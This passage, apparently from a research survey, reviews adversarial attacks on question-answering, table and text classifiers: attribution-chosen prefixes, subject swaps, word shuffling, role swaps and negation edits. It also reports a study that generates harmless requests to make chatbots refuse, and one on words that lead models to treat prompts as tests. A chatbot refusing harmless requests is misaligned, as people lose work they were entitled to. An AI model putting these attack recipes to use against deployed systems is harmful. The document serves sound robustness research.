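To measure how few words the models needed, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they were the top-scoring words in a question. They then made lists of between 0 and 5,305 of the highest-ranked words. For each list, they deleted all words not on it from every question and ran the model again.

With "color" as the only remaining word, the image model kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of that didn't depend on the question, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy even when every question was empty, answering about 27% of questions correctly.

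After "color", the next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses such words to identify the type of answer needed, such as a number or a color, and then uses the image to choose among the few answers of that type.

The table model needed five entries to exceed half of its full accuracy. Four were the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and the fifth was a marker that the software adds when part of a question matches the table. The model also still received a separate input showing which columns matched the original question, so the five entries were not its only information.

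The table model often chose operations without regard to the question. On average, 36.9% of the operations it selected matched those it selected when the question was empty. For 68 tables, whose characteristic column names came mostly from medal tables ("gold", "silver", "nation"), its default program included an operation that excludes the last row. That makes sense when the last row holds totals, but it wrongly excludes a country when the last row holds one.

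Mudrakarta and colleagues call the deletion experiment an overstability test. It is weaker evidence of insensitivity than the name suggests, because the question "color" has no clear right answer. The experiment measures how much accuracy the models keep without most of the words, which depends on the test set as well as the model. A model can score well on empty questions if people tend to ask the obvious thing about each picture.

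### Replacing the subject

In the next attack, Mudrakarta and colleagues did try to change the right answer, by replacing the subject of each question with a noun that had low attribution scores wherever it appeared. They tried ten such nouns, including "childhood", "copyrights", "critter", "jumper" and "tweet", and averaged the results. The image model kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

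This is an insensitivity attack, but the 75.6% isn't a rate of proven errors. Some of the edited questions must be nonsense, since "What color is the childhood?" has no answer. For others, the old answer may still be right. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" was "no", then "no" is probably also the answer to "Is there a critter?" Nobody checked the edited questions by hand, so there is no validity rate for correcting the figure.

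The model's reliance on the image also inflates the figure. If most of the questions it answers correctly with all the words removed are ones it also answers correctly in full, then roughly four in ten of its correct answers would stay the same without any words. Replacing one noun is unlikely to change many of those answers. They still show a failure to use the question, but they have little to do with the inserted noun's low score.

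The attack used attributions to choose which noun to insert. That noun replaced the question's subject, whatever the subject's own attribution score. Mudrakarta and colleagues do not report repeating the experiment with high-scoring replacements, which would have shown whether the choice of noun mattered.

### Adding phrases that mean nothing

For the prefix attacks, the researchers took generic words with high scores and combined them by hand into phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words". As controls, they also tested phrases made of low-scoring words. The image model's accuracy without any prefix was 61.1%.

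| Prefix | Scores of its words | Image model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | high | 35.5% |
| in not many words | high | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | high | 31.7% |
| All three combined | high | 19% |
| answer this | low | 55.7% |
| tell me | low | 51.3% |
| answer this for me | low | 49.8% |
| All three combined | low | 46.9% |

The combined rows give the attacker three attempts at each question and count the model as correct only if it answers correctly every time. With just one of these phrases, the model's accuracy is 32% to 36%, compared with 19% in the combined rows. Even the single-phrase accuracy is close to the roughly 27% that the model scores with no question.

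The controls show that any prefix does some harm, and that prefixes made of high-scoring words do much more. The attack phrases are longer on average, which could explain part of the difference, but the attack phrase "in not many words" and the control "answer this for me" both have four words, and their results differ by 17 points.

The table model was even more fragile. The researchers put the phrases either before or after the question. Without the phrases, the model's accuracy was 33.5%.

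| Phrase | Scores of its words | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | high | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | high | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | high | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | high | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer | low | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know | low | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The attributions help explain these failures because they link words to particular operations. "Not" made the model more likely to choose "next", "last" or "min", whether or not the question called for them.

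Combining the four attack phrases lowered accuracy to 3.3%, while combining the two control phrases lowered it to 27.1%. The first two attack phrases alone lowered accuracy to 5.6%, so the gap remains very large when each side has two phrases.

### Deleting small words and reordering rows

If generic words have too much influence, removing them should also cause errors. The table model answered "what ethnicity is at the top?" correctly because the word "at" led it to choose the operation "next". Without "at", it chose a different operation and got the answer wrong. Deleting a hand-picked list of such words from the questions it had answered correctly lowered its overall accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%.

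The researchers avoided standard lists of small words because these include words like "after", which matters in "who ranked right after turkey?" Their own list still contains "from" and "only", which can matter too, so a few of the new errors may occur because the edit changed the question's meaning. The attack is otherwise realistic, since people often type phrases like "top ethnicity" into a search box.

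The last attack on the table model rearranges the table and leaves the question unchanged. Asked "which nation earned the most gold medals", the model chose "first" instead of looking for the largest number, and the attributions showed that the word "gold" had prompted this choice. Its answer was right only because the table happened to list the countries in order of gold medals. To see how often the model depended on the table's order, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on an existing set of rearranged tables, and its accuracy fell to 23%. The attributions prompted this test but were not used to rearrange the tables.

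### Two opposite faults with a common source

Models often give the same answer after the question's subject is replaced, though the answer should usually change, and this exposes insensitivity. Adding the prefix "in not many words" exposes oversensitivity, because it often changes an answer that should stay the same. Deleting small words and reordering rows also test for oversensitivity, since neither should affect the answer.

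Mudrakarta and colleagues' strongest attacks added phrases to the questions, cutting accuracy from 61.1% to 19% on one model and from 33.5% to 3.3% on another. These results measure how easily irrelevant words can mislead the models, and a model could take account of every noun in a question and still fail in this way. Summaries of the work tend to miss this, and the abstract makes it easy to miss because it gives the figures right after saying that the models ignore important words and that the attacks exploit this.

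The faults are still plausibly linked. The image model may infer the type of answer from a few generic words and the answer itself from the image. If so, changing "What color is the bus?" to "What color is the jumper?" would leave the answer the same, because the expected answer is still a color and the image hasn't changed. Adding "in not many words" to the original question would change the answer, because "many" suggests a number.

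Attributions reflect this division of influence. A question's scores have a fixed total, so higher scores for the generic words leave less for the nouns, unless negative scores make up the difference. A tester can therefore use a single list of scores to plan both attacks, but has to run each one separately to find out whether it works.

### Predicting which AddSent attacks succeed

Mudrakarta and colleagues used the paragraph model to test whether attributions could predict when someone else's attack, AddSent, would succeed. AddSent adds a misleading sentence that resembles the question but changes some of its words. The sentence should still mislead the model if the attack changes only words the model ignores, but not if it changes a word the model relies on, because the sentence should then no longer look like an answer.

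Individual examples fit this account. The word "Super" had a low score in "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", and a sentence about what happened after "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. In a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had a high score, and a sentence about New Zealand did not mislead the model.

Of 1,000 attacks on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, 508 succeeded and 492 failed. The attacks failed in 63% of cases where the question contained a high-scoring noun or adjective that was missing from the added sentence, and in 40% of the remaining cases.

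These percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600. The rule would have correctly predicted the outcome of about 61% of the attacks, compared with 51% for always predicting success. The attributions therefore provide some information about which attacks will work, but not much.

Some of that information might have been available without attributions. Jia and Liang had already found that AddSent fails more often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the questions on which one model withstood the attack and 11.8% of those on which the model failed. When one word of a short question is changed, the added sentence bears little resemblance to the question. A sentence that lacks a high-scoring noun also shares one fewer word with the question, so the number of shared words could account for part of the 23-point gap. Comparing attacks that drop a high-scoring noun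 with attacks that drop a low-scoring one would separate the two explanations.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also repaired five failed attacks by putting high-scoring words back. Adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect on the question "Who was Count of Melfi", but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" misled the model. In three of the five attacks, they also moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph, so the restored words may not fully explain why the repairs worked.

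### Limits of the 2018 experiments

People wrote only a few attack phrases, by hand, after studying the scores. These phrases differ from the controls in grammar as well as in score. For example, "what is the answer to" is awkward before another question, while "tell me" often reads naturally. A larger experiment could have generated many phrases at random from high-scoring and low-scoring words.

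Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded image questions from the attribution analysis when the model gave the same answer without the question. These were the cases in which the model most clearly ignored the words. The resulting lists therefore describe how the model uses words when they make some difference, and leave out the cases where a tester would find the most insensitivity to wording.

With only one model for each task, it is also impossible to tell whether a fault comes from the model's design, the training data or both. A follow-up two years later tested the image attacks on other models and on a very different set of questions.

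### Questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. The questions are conversational, and many cannot be answered because the photograph is unsuitable, so "unanswerable" is a common correct response.

Halbe attacked Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and a second model with the same design as the image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues attacked, but trained on VizWiz. The attributions came from a third model and a larger dataset of ordinary image questions, in which the words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" had high scores. The attacks therefore also tested whether words chosen using one model work against others.

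| Question | Pythia's accuracy | Accuracy of the 2017 design |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 48.8% |
| With "answer this for me" in front | 46.3% | 45.9% |
| With "in not many words" in front | 42.3% | 44.5% |
| With the most damaging combination of phrases | 38.2% | 38.4% |
| Empty | 35.4% | 38.4% |

The most damaging phrases reduced both models' performance almost to what it was with no question. In one example, the word "many" changed the answer from "yellow" to "1", as one would expect if the model takes the word as a sign that the question calls for a number.

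The evidence that attributions helped to choose the phrases is weaker than in 2018. In 2018, "answer this for me" was a control and did much less damage than the attack phrases. On VizWiz, it lowered Pythia's score by almost 7 points, compared with nearly 11 for "in not many words". The effects of the two phrases on the other model differed by only 1.4 points. Much of the damage may come from adding any phrase to the question.

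The errors were also of a different kind. The strongest attack on Pythia raised its share of "unanswerable" responses from 58% to 97%. Such a response is frustrating for a blind person who wants to know what is in a tin, but it is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer. Accuracy stayed above 35% because "unanswerable" is so often correct.

Halbe then tried the insensitivity attack, replacing words in the questions with low-scoring ones that changed the meaning. In most cases the answer became "unanswerable". Halbe concludes that the model doesn't rely too heavily on the image, which is the opposite of the 2018 result. The results probably differ because VizWiz includes many questions that don't fit the picture, while the earlier image model had learned to give an ordinary answer to everything. But Halbe gives no percentage for this test, and Pythia's answer to most of the original questions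 was already "unanswerable", so an unknown share of these responses may have nothing to do with the edit.

### Later uses of the method

Like the prefix attacks, most later attacks of this kind insert words that have too much influence. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied Integrated Gradients to the connections between words inside BERT, scoring pairs of words instead of single words. They collected the highest-scoring combinations from 3,000 texts and inserted them into other texts at the same relative position.

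In natural language inference, inserting "with" and "math" into the second sentence lowered accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. In film reviews, the best combination lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 92.79% to 54.95%. The inference result probably overstates the model's oversensitivity, because a sentence that mentions math may no longer follow from one that doesn't, and the accuracy figures still use the original labels.

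The method has also reached chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, call this oversensitivity, although they don't compare an original text with an edited one. They proceed as follows:

1. For each chatbot, they train a small classifier to predict which requests it will refuse.
2. They use Integrated Gradients on the classifier to find the words that contribute most to a predicted refusal.
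3. They have a language model write new, harmless requests around those words.
4. They run the chatbot itself on the new requests and count the refusals.

The attack computes gradients on the small classifier instead of the chatbot, so it works on models whose parameters are secret. Pu and colleagues collected 450,000 requests in this way for 25 language models. Gemma models refused most often, and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused least often. Words related to theft or insults ranked highly across several model families.

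Pu and colleagues also divide each word's score by how common the word is in English. This ranks words such as "sneak" higher, but it ranks generic words like "many" and "not" lower, and those are the kind of words Mudrakarta and colleagues used in their prefixes. A tester who adopted the adjustment for other purposes could easily overlook this weakness.

Other researchers use only the first two steps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to 300 prompts to list the words and symbols that lead two small language models to treat a prompt as a test. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) discusses using attributions to choose which words to attack, and warns that deleting words one at a time can give a wrong estimate of their importance.

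### The same weaknesses in newer models

Researchers have also returned, without using attributions, to the weaknesses found in 2018. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, rearranged tables from the collection on which Neural Programmer had failed, after removing questions whose answer depends on row order. GPT-4o's score, out of 1, fell from 0.95 to 0.91 (about 4%) when they reversed the rows and to 0.78 when they shuffled both rows and columns at random. Neural Programmer had lost almost a third of its accuracy on rearranged tables. The experiments used different rearrangements and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but row order seems to matter much less than it did. Column order is a bigger problem, and *MMTU* (2025) likewise reports that shuffling columns hurt four leading models more than shuffling rows.

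Additions to a question also affect newer image models less. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added unnecessary descriptions to 1,000 questions, such as where a person in the picture is standing, and used human answers to check that the additions hadn't changed the right answer. On yes/no and numeric questions, the effect on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from a gain of 0.3% to a loss of 13.1%. A single prefix had cut the 2017 image model's accuracy by nearly half. But Shah and colleagues didn't choose their additions to exploit words the models rely on, so a more targeted attack might do more damage.

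The 2017 image model relied on the picture and neglected the question, but recent models can also be insensitive to the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the part of a picture that a question was about, the models they tested gave the same output for 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the test. A simple classifier trained on the internal values of the component that processes the image could often detect the alteration, so the information was available inside the model even though it didn't change the answer.

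## How are attacks built on ignored word order?

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" use the same words to describe different events. A classifier that ignores word order gives both the same output, so an attacker can change what a text means by rearranging its words without changing how it is classified.

Random shuffling is a poor way to build these attacks. The words of "the dog bit the man" can be arranged in 60 distinct orders, but only two are ordinary English sentences. Most of the others are meaningless, like "man the bit dog the". A role swap exchanges only the two nouns, giving "the man bit the dog", which is still grammatical but reverses who bit whom.

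A swap doesn't always change the true label. Both dog sentences are about equally unpleasant, so a sentiment classifier should probably treat them alike, but a natural language inference model should not, because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Reviews are vulnerable when they compare things. For example, "The sequel is better than the original" praises the sequel, while the swapped version criticises it.

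### From shuffling to an attack

A tester can get from a suspicion to a confirmed attack in four steps:

1. Screen the model. Take texts that it classifies correctly, shuffle their words at random and run it again. If most predictions survive, and the words' attribution scores also stay about the same, the model may be ignoring order.
2. Generate reorderings that stay grammatical, for example by exchanging two names, two places or two adjectives.
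3. Ask people to label the reordered texts, and keep those whose true label has changed.
4. Run the model on the texts that remain and count the unchanged predictions.

Suppose readers judge that the label changed in 120 of 200 swapped texts. If the model keeps its old prediction on 90 of those 120, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. The other 80 texts don't count, because an unchanged prediction is correct for them.

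All four steps require only black-box access, unless the tester wants gradient-based attributions. Researchers have often stopped after the first step because shuffling is easy and requires no human readers.

### Shuffling the GLUE tasks

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, applied the first step to GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which 14 models had already outscored a human baseline. They trained classifiers based on BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six GLUE tasks with two labels each. For every classifier and task, they built a shuffled test set:

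1. They kept examples in which the text they planned to shuffle was a single sentence of more than three words.
2. They kept only the examples that the classifier got right.
3. They discarded examples at random until the two labels were equally common.
4. They shuffled the words of one sentence, leaving its final punctuation and any accompanying text unchanged.

The selection removed about a third of the data. Accuracy on what remained was 100% before shuffling, by construction, and guessing would give 50%. The word-order sensitivity score places the accuracy after shuffling between those two points:

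score = (100 − accuracy on shuffled text) / 50

A score of 0 means that no prediction changed, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On CoLA, accuracy after shuffling was 50.69%, so the score is 49.31/50, or 0.99. On RTE it was 75.69%, which gives 24.31/50, or 0.49. On QQP it was 83.19%, which gives 16.81/50, or 0.34. These are the averages over the three models and ten random shuffles, with results for a second edit in the last column:

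| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy, single words shuffled | Sensitivity score | Accuracy, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.69% | 0.99 | 71.75% |
| RTE | Does a sentence follow from a text? | 75.69% | 0.49 | 85.86% |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 83.19% | 0.34 | 86.90% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.89% | 0.32 | 96.51% |
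| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive? | 84.04% | 0.32 | 97.78% |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 89.42% | 0.21 | 94.31% |

CoLA is the only task where shuffling has a definite effect on the true label, because it makes grammatical sentences ungrammatical. The classifiers correctly labeled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, so models of this kind can detect disordered words when the task requires it.

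On the other five tasks, roughly 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed correct, and average confidence fell by only about 2%. In a seventh task, the models rate similarity from 0 to 5 instead of choosing a label. The correlation between their ratings and the reference ratings fell from 89.67 to 87.80, on a scale to 100.

Some of the unchanged predictions are correct, because half of the QQP examples are pairs of questions that aren't duplicates, and scrambling one question doesn't make them duplicates. But the classifiers did poorly on the real duplicates. Only 16.81% of all predictions changed, so even if every change came from a duplicate pair, the classifiers still called about two thirds of those pairs duplicates after one question had been scrambled into nonsense.

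The noun swaps come closer to a real attack because they often change the meaning and usually leave the grammar intact. But Pham and colleagues picked the nouns at random and report no human labels for the results. One of their examples turns a question about smoking marijuana and lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The CoLA classifiers' predictions changed on 28% of the swapped sentences, which suggests that many of the swaps damaged the grammar. Swapping two nouns in a film review seldom affects whether the critic liked the film, so most of the 97.78% of SST-2 predictions that stayed the same may be correct.

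### What the classifiers used instead

Pham and colleagues computed LIME scores for RoBERTa before and after shuffling, on 100 examples per task, to see which words the predictions depended on. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. Some stability was likely because they had chosen examples whose predictions stayed the same across five different shuffles. An average can also stay the same while individual words gain or lose importance.

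On SST-2, a single word was often enough to predict a sentence's label. The researchers took the word with the highest LIME score in each sentence and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, such as "thrilling", the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word can predict at least 60% of the labels in the development set, the labelled examples they used for testing.

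That estimate seems too high. The dictionary contained only 57% of the top-scoring words, and the sentences came from a subset of about 65% of the development set, so the direct evidence covers roughly 37% of the full set. The test is also partly circular, because LIME's top word is the one that most supports the model's prediction, and that prediction was correct on every sentence in the subset. A person who didn't know the prediction would have to choose the decisive word some other way.

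The QNLI evidence is better because it includes an intervention. A passage says that Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first manned landing, and the classifier correctly judged that this answers how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. Swapping two nouns changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" The passage doesn't answer that, but the classifier kept its prediction, with a confidence of 0.99. This is an insensitivity attack because any reader can see that the right answer has changed.

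Pham and colleagues suspected that the classifier was matching similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. Among the model's 144 attention heads, they found 15 that did this. Disabling those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.54% on a set where guessing gives 50%, while disabling 15 heads at random lowered it only to 96.96%. So word matching, which doesn't depend on word order, accounts for a large part of the classifier's success on this task.

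### Can people still read shuffled text?

A reader would probably take "thrilling film are performances the" as praise. If so, a classifier that still labels it "positive" is right, and the shuffling has exposed no fault. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that both human readers and language models can cope with considerable disorder. Pham and colleagues also cite a study in which scrambled sentences produced as strong a response in people as intact ones, provided that nearby words still belonged together.

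This objection seriously weakens the results of Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*. They shuffled texts that a classifier had labelled correctly and measured how often it gave the same label. They used two datasets, SST-2 and TREC-6, which sorts questions into six types, such as those about people, places or numbers.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | TREC-6 accuracy | SST-2, same label after shuffling | TREC-6, same label after shuffling |
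|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, a network that detects short phrases | 79.5% | 84.8% | 93.3% | 85.8% |
| LSTM | 80.3% | 82.6% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT, a pretrained LSTM | 85.8% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 92.5% | 95.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |

Taware and colleagues treat the high percentages as a sign that the models rely on keywords. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the percentages don't show that the models made errors. Most readers would see that one of the shuffled questions, "Hawaii state a When did become", asks for a date. If shuffled questions generally remain this readable, BERT was wrong to change its labels on a third of TREC-6, and its fault is oversensitivity to word order.

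In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on classifiers built from two sentence encoders, models that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. With one of them, MPNet, shuffling the words lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 76.8% on TREC questions and from 93.8% to 85.5% on long film reviews. It made almost no difference on BBC news articles sorted into five topics (97.3% against 97.0%). Ignoring word order does no harm on this task because words such as "goal" and "referee" show that an article is about sport in any order.

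The objection applies less to inference tasks, because whether one sentence follows from another often depends on who did what. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 versions of each sentence pair, shuffling both sentences so that no word kept its place. They report that RoBERTa gave the original label to at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of pairs in MNLI, a large inference dataset with three labels.

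That figure means very little, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random would miss on all 100 versions with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰ and so score almost 100%. It is more informative that when RoBERTa was right about the original pair, it also gave the right label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. A program that only counts words would score 100% on this measure, while a model that recognised the text as meaningless would either guess or answer "neutral" every time. RoBERTa also gave its answers with high confidence. Older networks behaved more like word counters, and one called InferSent scored 84.2%. In a Chinese version of the experiment, RoBERTa scored 72.6%.

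Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. One was right 58.1% of the time and the other 37.8%, where guessing would give about 33%. The researchers conclude that people can't do the task well. They had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its perfect score can't be fairly compared with the experts' scores. The first expert's result suggests that a careful reader can recover the original label fairly often. In one of theπaper's examples, the two sentences have nearly the same words, but the first contains "n't", which is a strong hint of a contradiction in any order.

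Gupta and colleagues, whose word-salad experiments were among the first on this question, used three edits that keep all the words: sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, and shuffling until no two neighbours from the original remained together. They measured how often RoBERTa's label stayed the same:

| Edit | Inference (MNLI) | Duplicate questions (QQP) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
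| Sorted | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Reversed | 76.9% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Shuffled | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Crowdworkers judged about 94% to 96% of such sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. When asked to label inference pairs, they were right on 35% of the edited pairs and 77% of the originals. This only partly answers the objection, because only a third of the edited pairs had kept all their words. The rest came from harsher edits that dropped, replaced or copied words, so the 35% is weak evidence about reordering alone. The labelling test also didn't cover sentiment, where a reader may find a sorted film review incomprehensible and still see from "by-the-numbers" that the critic was unimpressed.

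Both studies give some reason to think RoBERTa's confidence in shuffled inference pairs is unwarranted, but an insensitivity attack requires the correct label to change, and neither study shows that it did.

### Swaps that readers have labelled

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, avoid the problem by making reorderings that people can read and then asking people what they mean. Their task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are not, although they contain the same words. They built such pairs as follows:

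1. A program tags every word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective, person or location.
2. It refills each slot with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence, so "New York" and "Florida" can change places.
3. A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best one only if it is about as natural as the original. About 3% of the source sentences yield a usable swap.
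4. People correct or reject the new sentence without seeing the original.
5. Five other judgments decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases, and the pair stays only if at least four agree.

These judgments give a validity rate, the share of swaps that people confirmed had changed the right answer. The rate was 67% for Quora questions and 88% for Wikipedia sentences. Even with a language model choosing natural swaps, a third of the Quora swaps left the meaning the same. Random noun swaps without a human check, like those in *Out of Order*, could easily have a lower rate.

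To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. They then trained six models on ordinary Quora pairs and tested them on 677 PAWS pairs from the same source. Next they added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested the models again. Four of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on PAWS, ordinary training | Accuracy on PAWS, with PAWS training pairs |
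|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model, using single words and adjacent pairs | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN, a small network that compares words across sentences | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the Quora-based pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. After ordinary training, BERT scored barely higher, although its accuracy on the usual Quora test was 90.5%. Readers have confirmed that the other pairs differ in meaning, so an answer that stays the same when the word order changes is wrong for those pairs.

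The training data explains much of the failure. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 Quora pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model that learns to treat the same words as the same meaning is therefore right on most of the few pairs that could show it that word order matters. Training on the additional pairs corrected most of the fault in BERT without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. It did almost nothing for the bag-of-words model, which uses adjacent words but no wider context.

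### Noticing disorder and understanding order

Classifiers often receive information about word order that they don't use. Chavan and colleagues trained a small network to tell shuffled sentences from intact ones using only MPNet's output, and it was right on 89.6% of TREC sentences and 99.8% of BBC texts. The ordinary classifiers received the same kind of output but hadn't learned to use the word-order information in it.

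Training does little to make classifiers use word order. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled texts and tested it on normal ones. On MNLI, it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on normal text. If correct word order adds so little to the test score, a model can do well without using it much.

Pham and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by adding a training step before the usual training on each GLUE task. They made fake sentences by swapping two random words in real ones, then trained the model to tell real from fake. Sensitivity scores rose on all five tasks, including from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. Accuracy on normal text changed little. Averaged over five runs, it rose by about one point on RTE and by 0.06 to 0.14 points on three other tasks, and fell by 0.28 points on SST-2.

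They read the small gains as evidence that attention to order helps. Except on RTE, the gains are too small to be strong evidence, though they do suggest that greater sensitivity to order does little harm. Sinha and colleagues produced a larger change by training RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs for which at least one shuffled version got the original label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on unshuffled pairs stayed at about 91%.

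Pretraining seems to help models recognise shuffled text. Taware and colleagues gave their models an extra label for such text. BERT then recognised 98% of the shuffled film reviews, but the plain LSTM recognised only 33%, and the LSTM's accuracy on normal reviews fell by 12 percentage points.

None of this training directly teaches a model to tell who bit whom. A classifier can learn to reject "man the bit dog the" as ungrammatical and still treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as equivalent. A high sensitivity score on shuffled text therefore doesn't show that a model can detect role swaps, and a tester who stops at the screening step could pass a vulnerable model.

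### Word order in newer language models

All of these classifiers are built on models from before 2022. Many developers now use a large language model to label text or judge another model's answer, but the more recent evidence on word order mostly concerns other abilities.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, come closest to testing role swaps. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a version that keeps the roles but changes the grammar ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that keeps the grammar but reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In the language models BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity between two sentences' internal values depended on the grammar, not on whether the roles matched. People's similarity ratings did reflect the roles.

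Some attention heads still tracked the roles reliably, so the models had the information, but it influenced them less than it influences people. Denning and colleagues chose to examine internal values instead of asking the models questions, and they left out models trained on human feedback, as most chatbots are. A model with these internal values might nonetheless answer correctly when asked who saved whom.

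*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests models on scrambled fixed expressions, which normally have only one correct order. The models often explain an expression correctly but fail to restore its order. Older classifiers could similarly recover the gist without the structure, although explaining a scrambled expression correctly is not an error.

Whether order matters also depends on the task. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), fully scrambling the text brought the word-level accuracy of two multilingual masked language models, which predict hidden words, close to zero in every language tested. A classifier can still label the sentiment of scrambled text correctly because one telling word may be enough, but predicting a missing word depends much more on the words next to it.

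Current models react to the order of larger units of text, sometimes far too much. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that even the strongest models it tested lost accuracy when the choices in a question were reordered. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models prompts containing many separate items with different labels. Every model's accuracy varied by at least 40 percentage points depending on where the items with the majority label appeared, and the accuracy of models such as Llama 4 Maverick varied by about 90. These results don't rule out the older problem of models ignoring word order within a sentence, since a model could have both weaknesses.

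The newer studies leave it uncertain whether a role swap would cause errors in a classifier or judge built on a current language model. The direct test is a set of fluent swaps with human labels, as in PAWS. New swaps would be best, because the PAWS pairs have been public for years and a recent model's training data may include them with their labels.

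## How are attacks built on ignored negation?

Since "not" fits into almost any English sentence, a tester can produce thousands of negated texts with a short program. Determining what each text means is harder, because the effect of "not" depends on the words around it.

### Why a model can learn to ignore "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* points out that "not" can apply to any concept, so it tells a model nothing about the answer on its own. An invented set of 200 very short reviews shows what follows for a classifier:

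| Text | Number of reviews | True label |
|---|---|---|
| good | 90 | positive |
| bad | 90 | negative |
| not good | 10 | negative |
| not bad | 10 | positive |

"Not" appears in ten positive and ten negative reviews, so a program given only this word can do no better than guess. "Good" is more useful, because 90 of the 100 reviews that contain it are positive. A word-counting model fitted to these reviews in the usual way will give "not" a weight of zero. It will label 180 of the 200 reviews correctly, and all 20 errors will be on negated reviews. Its accuracy would also be 90% on a test set with the same proportions, even though it is zero on negated text.

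A neural network can learn that "not" reverses the word it governs, but only a tenth of these reviews give it any reason to.

Real data are rarely so balanced. If people use "not" more often in complaints than in praise, a model can learn to treat it as a slightly negative word. *How Language Models Process Negation* cites earlier findings that negation words also predict labels in inference datasets. A model that has learned such a cue responds to "not" by shifting its prediction in the same direction whatever comes next, so it may classify "not good" correctly but will still misclassify "not bad".

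### Inserting, removing and moving a "not"

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it applies to. In "You are not an idiot", the scope includes "an idiot", so the sentence denies the insult. In "You are not only stupid", the negation applies to "only", and the sentence calls the reader stupid and promises worse. Here is how the main edits work on a classifier that looks for abuse:

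| Edit | Original | Edited text | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | You are an idiot. | You are not an idiot. | changes to harmless |
| Insert "not only" | You are stupid. | You are not only stupid. | stays abusive |
| Remove "not" | Refugees do not deserve to die. | Refugees deserve to die. | changes to abusive |
| Move "not" | He is not honest, he is a fool. | He is honest, he is not a fool. | changes to harmless |

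Moving a "not" keeps all the words, so it is a test of word order as well as negation.

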